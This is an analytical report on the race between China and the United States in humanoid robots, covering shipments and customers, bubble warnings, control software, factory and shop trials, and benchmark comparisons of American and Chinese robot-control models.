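Factories and an ageing population are the usual reasons for supporting robots. Hannas and colleagues describe a more ambitious reason, that embodied AI may be a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The argument starts with language models, which learn from descriptions of the world. They learn the word "heavy" only through its relations to other words, while a person learns it by lifting things. Supporters argue that intelligence develops through this kind of contact between a brain, a body and its surroundings, because acting in the world reveals mistakes that a text might repeat, as when a robot misjudges a weight and drops the box. A robot can also create new data by trying things, and connected robots could share what each has learned.

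Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University say the lack of physical interaction is already a bottleneck for large models. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has argued that embodied intelligence will push AI towards artificial general intelligence. If they are right, China's factories and cheap robots would give it an advantage in developing general intelligence as well as in manufacturing.

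So far, though, language models have helped robotics more than robotics has helped them. The leading approach to robot control, the vision-language-action model, starts with a language model that has already learned from text and images, and adds the ability to produce movements. The neuroscientist Pu Muming describes a language model as the robot's "brain". On that view, better language models make for better robots, and the American lead in models is an advantage in robotics too.

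Language models have also kept improving quickly without bodies, according to Epoch AI's index. This counts against the claim that they have already reached a bottleneck, but not against the weaker claim that they will eventually need physical experience, since the index doesn't test physical skills. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that embodiment won't automatically produce AGI and that much of the research may only produce better robots. Their evidence shows that the idea has prominent supporters in China, but doesn't show that it works.

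### Who the customers are

Most humanoid robots go to entertainment, data collection and research, which together made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Service and guide work made up about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehouses and logistics 5%. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots shipped. IDC found a similar pattern in April, with over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

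Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict this, saying that "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70% of shipments. The word "commercial" could explain most of the difference. A company that rents out dancing robots and a theme park that buys robot guides are both commercial customers, but neither uses the robots for industrial work.

The two largest makers, Unitree and AgiBot, have different customers. Unitree sells its humanoids mainly to universities and research institutes, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. In its filing, Unitree attributes 73.6% of its humanoid revenue to research and education and about 9% to industry, eWeek reports. State-owned power and oil companies also buy from Unitree, but mainly four-legged robots for inspecting dangerous sites. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with companies that rent out robots for performances, and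 its G2 works on some electronics and car-parts production lines. UBTech, a much smaller seller in the first half, depends more on car and electronics factories.

HRAA estimates that Chinese companies exported about 30% of their humanoids in 2025 and that North America took 30% of those exports. Given HRAA's total of 20,000, about 1,800 robots went to North America, probably more than all the American makers shipped. Many of them presumably went to laboratories, so American robotics research may depend partly on Chinese hardware.

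The share that the Chinese state buys is harder to find, because none of the market researchers' breakdowns separates out purchases that depend on public money. Webtekno names the state's training centres, or "robot schools", as one of the biggest reasons for Chinese demand. Many of the universities are also public, and some private buyers receive subsidies.

### The warning of a bubble

In November 2025 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, counted about 150 humanoid robot companies. One of its representatives warned that an overcrowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research, MERICS reports.

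Financial regulators are also slowing stock-market listings by humanoid makers while they examine whether high valuations and revenue from state-backed projects reflect real commercial demand, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. AgiBot began the process of listing in Hong Kong in July 2026 but had reportedly paused it by October, according to UDN's *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占*. Unitree listed in August, and its shares then lost more than half their value before partly recovering. Its third-quarter revenue rose by 70%, but profit fell by 17% as research spending more than tripled.

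Unitree has made a profit from sales to laboratories, shows and training centres, but these sales don't show that a humanoid can do a job more cheaply than a person. Laboratories buy robots to study them, and audiences may pay to see them because they are still a novelty. Training centres buy robots in the hope of making later ones useful, so a government could keep that demand growing for years before any factory saved money by using them.

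Repeat orders from unsubsidised factories would be much better evidence. In an early sign of factory demand, UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S industrial robots to 5,000, up from between 2,000 and 3,000. But Counterpoint's analyst says the use of humanoids in manufacturing and logistics was still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, when most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops. He expects more noticeable growth in factories and logistics in the first half of 2027.

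AgiBot has proposed a measure that multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by how productive they are. It would be more informative than shipments, because a shipped robot that sits in a storeroom adds nothing to the total. The measure would be most useful if someone other than the manufacturer recorded the hours and checked the output.

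## What humanoid robots can do in tests and at work

Shipments show how many humanoids companies make, but not what the robots can do. That depends mostly on the software that controls them, and it is much less clear which country leads in software than which leads in production.

### How the control software works

Most current humanoids split control between two systems. One, the movement controller, keeps the robot balanced and drives its joints. Developers train it mostly in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once and falls cause no damage. Each virtual robot receives a reward for staying upright and following a command, such as walking forward at a set speed. Developers also vary the floor's friction and the robot's weight so that the controller still works on a real robot that differs slightly from the simulated one.

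*Simulation and Human Mocap* describes one such controller, Nvidia's HOVER, which was trained in simulation and then ran on real robots without further training. It accepts several kinds of command, such as a speed from a joystick or target positions for the head and hands, and turns them into rapid signals to the motors.

The commands can also come from a vision-language-action model. This model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces the next short series of movements. Developers usually train it by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records what the cameras see and how the robot moves. In its simplest form, training then reduces this quantity:

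error = average of (model's movement − person's movement)²

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 demonstrations for each physical test in *RoboDojo*, with three cameras and 25 readings a second. Demonstrations mostly show a task going well. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre off course, a model trained on them may have few examples of how to recover, so small errors tend to grow.

Delays cause errors too. The Chinese company Manifold AI uses a model that also predicts how the scene will look next, which takes a lot of calculation. Manifold cut the time for each batch of movements from about a second to under 40 milliseconds, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

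A general language model can sit above both systems and break a job into steps, such as fetching a rag first to clean up a spill. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra can also choose the exact positions for a robot's gripper. But Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot.

### Why running is easier than clearing a table

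Humanoid robots have become much faster runners. In April 2025, 21 of them started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and its team changed its batteries three times. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes. Many of the other robots still ran under remote control.

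The improvement in running is real, but running is unusually easy to practise in simulation. The robot's body hardly changes, the road is mostly flat, and a computer can easily check whether a virtual robot has fallen. Handling objects is much harder to practise this way. A cup, a towel and a bag of rice respond differently to a grip, and the robot's hand often blocks the camera's view as it touches the object.

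A robot that runs at record speed may still lack closely related skills. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. But the robots in that race stopped by running into a barrier, and one caught fire. The Games still show that Chinese makers have motors, joints and batteries that can support fast movement, which would matter a great deal if the software for handling objects improved.

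### Trials in factories and shops

Workplace results are most useful when they give the task, the success rate, the robot's speed compared with a worker's, the hours it ran and the number of times a person had to step in, but companies seldom publish all five.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a trial of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) says that DeepMind called the trial a pilot and that the robot corrected gaps in the trays by itself.

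That is a good result for a humanoid working with loose parts in a real factory. Its practical value depends on whether the 96% refers to single brackets or whole trays. If it refers to single brackets and a tray holds ten, the chance of filling a tray without an error is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. If it refers to whole trays, the robot is much closer to being useful. Infobae reports neither working hours nor how the robot's speed compares with a worker's, so it is unclear whether the robot would save Mercedes money.

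Figure AI, another American company, says its robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW's plant in South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts for welding. In November 2025 it reported that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Figure set a target of no human interventions per shift but didn't say how many there had been. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's Optimus robot was still in development and wasn't yet doing a significant amount of factory work.

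UBTech's founder has said that humanoids are half as efficient as a person, one of the few direct comparisons a maker has offered. Manifold AI says that a robot system using its model picks about 500 items an hour for a logistics company, with a peak of 680, and ran for three days without a mistake. Its engineers set the system up in a week. These are Manifold's own figures, and three days is a short time for a warehouse, but the results suggest that a Chinese model can already do a narrow job at a useful pace.

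AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, tried a much broader job on 2 and 3 November 2026, when six of its G2 robots staffed a shop in Shanghai for 24 hours. They completed 1,730 tasks, according to Antena 3's *6 roboți au fost puși să lucreze non-stop, 24 de ore* (2026). That is about one task per robot every five minutes. Of these tasks, 683 were interactions with customers rather than physical work. The robots also made 147 coffees and fetched or delivered products 369 times.

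Two of the six failed AgiBot's own criteria. One was supposed to clean, but it left the shop and didn't come back after an overflowing bin blocked its route. The other didn't restock the shelves consistently as products sold. AgiBot deserves some credit for letting these failures become public, since a short promotional video would have left them out. The failures also show why it is easier to start in a factory, where a robot can repeat the same few movements, than in a shop, where unexpected problems come up.

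### Language models in charge of a simulated humanoid

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis tested how well nine general language models could control a simulated Unitree G1. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models got five practice runs for each of ten household and industrial tasks, then had to do them in rooms with different layouts and lighting.

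*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts at tasks with a humanoid robot. With credit for partial progress, it scored 71.0, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. All nine models earned full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also earned full marks for playing a toy piano. But none of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. When a model put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

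Astra's 61% therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. A test with more laundry and less piano would have produced a much lower number. The hands and the control software also affect the result. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by another testing group, Robocurve, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve let the same model change the speed of the arms and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten and took four minutes.

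Another test, Robots' Last Exam, measures whether AI models can complete whole jobs, such as preparing a drink. In the first results, from 28 November, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of 16 jobs when it controlled grippers that could float through a simulated room, while GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports that none of the nine models completed any jobs when they controlled a simulated Astribot S1, a robot with a body and two arms. The limits of a robot's body, such as how far an arm can reach, seem to cause much of the difficulty.

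The Artificial Analysis test included nine models, all American, so it can't show whether Kimi or Qwen would have done better or worse.

### American and Chinese models on the same tasks

Few public tests compare robot-control models from both countries on the same tasks, and the main ones use robot arms at a table rather than humanoids. The most thorough is RoboDojo, which has 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones, such as stacking bowls, plugging in a charger and hanging up mugs. Academics from Hong Kong, mainland China, the United States and elsewhere built it without commercial funding.

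Chen and colleagues trained 30 models on the same demonstrations and tested them in simulation. They also tested ten of the models on three types of real two-armed robot, with 180 attempts per model. Three people scored each attempt on the real robots without knowing which model was controlling the robot. The results below are from July 2026.

| Model | Country | Success in simulation | Success on real arms |
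|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | China | 8.8% | – |
| π0.5 | United States | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | China | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | China | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| StarVLA-α | China | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GalaxeaVLA | China | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| π0 | United States | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | United States | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| InternVLA-A1 | China | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| Spirit v1.5 | China | 0.1% | 0.6% |
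| DM0 | China | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| People using remote control | – | 76.0% | 100.0% |

People controlling the same real arms never failed, so the arms could do everything the tasks required. The models caused the shortfall, which was far larger than any difference between the two countries.

In simulation, Tencent's Hy-Embodied beat π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, by about two percentage points. Four-fifths of that lead came from tasks that test memory, such as repeating the order in which another arm put objects in a basket. The two were close on most other kinds of task.

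Hy-Embodied coped worse than π0.5 with unfamiliar scenes. In one group of tasks, Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects. Hy-Embodied's score, which includes partial credit, fell from 22.0 to 1.6, while π0.5's fell from 20.9 to 5.8. Spatial Forcing, a modified version of π0.5, scored highest in the changed scenes, at 7.0. These results are some of the better evidence for an American lead in robot control, because useful robots will constantly encounter scenes that were not in their training data.

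π0.5 also led on the real arms, with 23 successes against 13 for InternVLA-A1. On two of the easier tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright, the two models tied with 11 successes each. On the other 16 tasks π0.5 succeeded 12 times and InternVLA-A1 twice. The American model's advantage was thus that it could do a wider range of things, though these are small numbers, and Chen and colleagues trained only one copy of each model for each type of arm.

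By late November the simulation ranking had changed completely. Manifold AI's WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview led with a success rate of 36%, four times the best result in July, and ahead of entries from Nvidia, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence. Manifold says the model can learn a new task from one human demonstration without changing its weights. In the company's own tests, it succeeded 66% of the time on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 28% for a more conventional model. A simulation result doesn't show how the model would do on real arms. InternVLA-A1 ranked 17th of 30 models by success rate in simulation in July, yet it came second on the real arms.

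Other rankings don't agree on a leader either:

- **RoboChallenge** has 30 tasks on real robots. In January 2026 Spirit v1.5, from the Hangzhou start-up Spirit AI, took first place from π0.5 with a success rate of 50.33%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026).
- **RoboArena** has volunteers at different laboratories compare two models on a real arm and choose the better one. In June, Spirit v1.6 scored 1,924 there and Nvidia's best model 1,881, eWeek's *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking* reports.
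- **RoboLab** has 120 simulated tasks, and NVIDIA runs it. A system called AMP1 leads with 86%, followed by SenseNova-RoboRSI, from China's SenseTime, with 57%. π0.5 has 28%.

Spirit v1.5 succeeded in half of its attempts on RoboChallenge but in only one of 180 on RoboDojo's real arms, so either result alone would be misleading. Differences in tasks and robots are unlikely to explain such a large gap on their own. How each model was prepared probably matters too. Chen and colleagues had to get 30 unfamiliar models working, whereas a company that enters its own model knows which settings suit it.

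Spirit's lead on RoboArena is also less secure than the headlines implied. If RoboArena's points work like Arena's, a 43-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that RoboArena flagged Spirit's score as based on few comparisons, and that some teams volunteered as judges but didn't finish their assigned comparisons. It concludes that no model dominates and that "anyone could still 'win' in robotics".

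The largest gap in the evidence is on the American side. Understanding Robots notes that outsiders have tested almost none of the top American companies' robot models. Generalist, Dyna, Skild, Figure and 1X publish videos and blog posts but don't release their models. The American entries in these rankings are therefore mostly models from Nvidia and academic institutes, along with π0.5, which came out in 2025. Chinese companies publish more of their models, so a Chinese model may rank first only because the best American ones were absent. It is equally possible that those American models are no better than the open ones. Google's 96% at Mercedes can't be used to compare the two countries, because no Chinese model has been tested on the same job.

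### Whether China's robots will give it better models

Many people expect China's lead in robot production to become a lead in software, because developers can train models on the data that robots record at work. Better models would then increase robot sales, and the additional robots would record more data.

If the roughly 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 each worked eight hours a day, they would produce 32,000 hours of recordings every day. That is perhaps as much data from real robots as Physical Intelligence collected for π0.5, which trained on tens of thousands of hours of it.

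But most of those hours would be far less useful than the ones in π0.5's training data. A robot that moves the same box all day produces thousands of nearly identical recordings. Many humanoids work as entertainers, and recordings of them dancing do little to teach a robot to pick up a cup. Robot companies may also be unable to get the data, since a car maker, for example, may not want them to have video of its production line. China's public training centres avoid some of these problems because they choose the tasks and share what they record, so they may matter more than the size of the fleet.

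The success of π0.5 supports both sides of this argument. Its large collection of robot data is probably one reason it has stayed competitive for so long, which suggests that data matters. But a company could collect 40,000 hours of data without a national fleet, by running a hundred robots eight hours a day for 50 days.

The opposing view is that the best American models will run on anyone's robots, so it matters little who makes the bodies. Some evidence supports this. Google used the same version of Gemini Robotics 2 on a humanoid with two different kinds of hand and on a pair of arms with simple grippers, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google DeepMind (2025) had already found that robots of one type could do some tasks learned on another. American models can also control Chinese hardware. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman,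 Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models control several robots, including a real four-legged one from Unitree.

AI models still don't transfer easily from one robot body to another. Apptronik's chief executive said that Google's models improved greatly over a few weeks of extra training before they went to the Mercedes factories. On RoboDojo, π0.5 succeeded in 22% of attempts with one type of arm and 3% with another. The two arms had different tasks, so the arms themselves may not explain the gap, but the result gives little support to the idea that a model can simply move between robots.

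Politics could also keep American models and Chinese robots apart. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. Google offers its newest robot model only to selected partners. If both restrictions last, American developers will have to use more expensive robots, and Chinese robot makers will have to use Chinese models or American ones with open weights.

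Data already moves between China and the United States more easily than robots do. Google trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on a Chinese dataset with 5,000 hours of robots handling objects, which gave the model a sense of touch that several robots could share, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). As long as Chinese developers publish data like this, American models will get some of the benefit of China's robots.

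For now, the case for better models seems somewhat stronger, because in July π0.5 and its modified version handled new scenes best without a large fleet behind them. This doesn't strongly favor American models, since Manifold's result shows that a Chinese developer can quickly move ahead, at least in simulation.

A company could test the value of the fleet by training the same model on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 hours of recordings from working robots, then trying each version on objects and rooms that the robots had never encountered. If the success rate kept rising, China's fleet would be a serious advantage. If it levelled off early, most of the extra recordings would be repetition. To judge the whole fleet, outsiders would also need to know how many hours the robots work, how much of that time the companies record, and how often people take over.

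To test the other position, researchers would have to run the best American and Chinese models on the same humanoids, including some made in each country, with the same small amount of training on each robot. The American argument would be much stronger if American models did better on a Unitree or AgiBot robot as well as on an Apollo. It would be stronger still if a new language model raised a robot's success rate without new robot data or changes to the control software.
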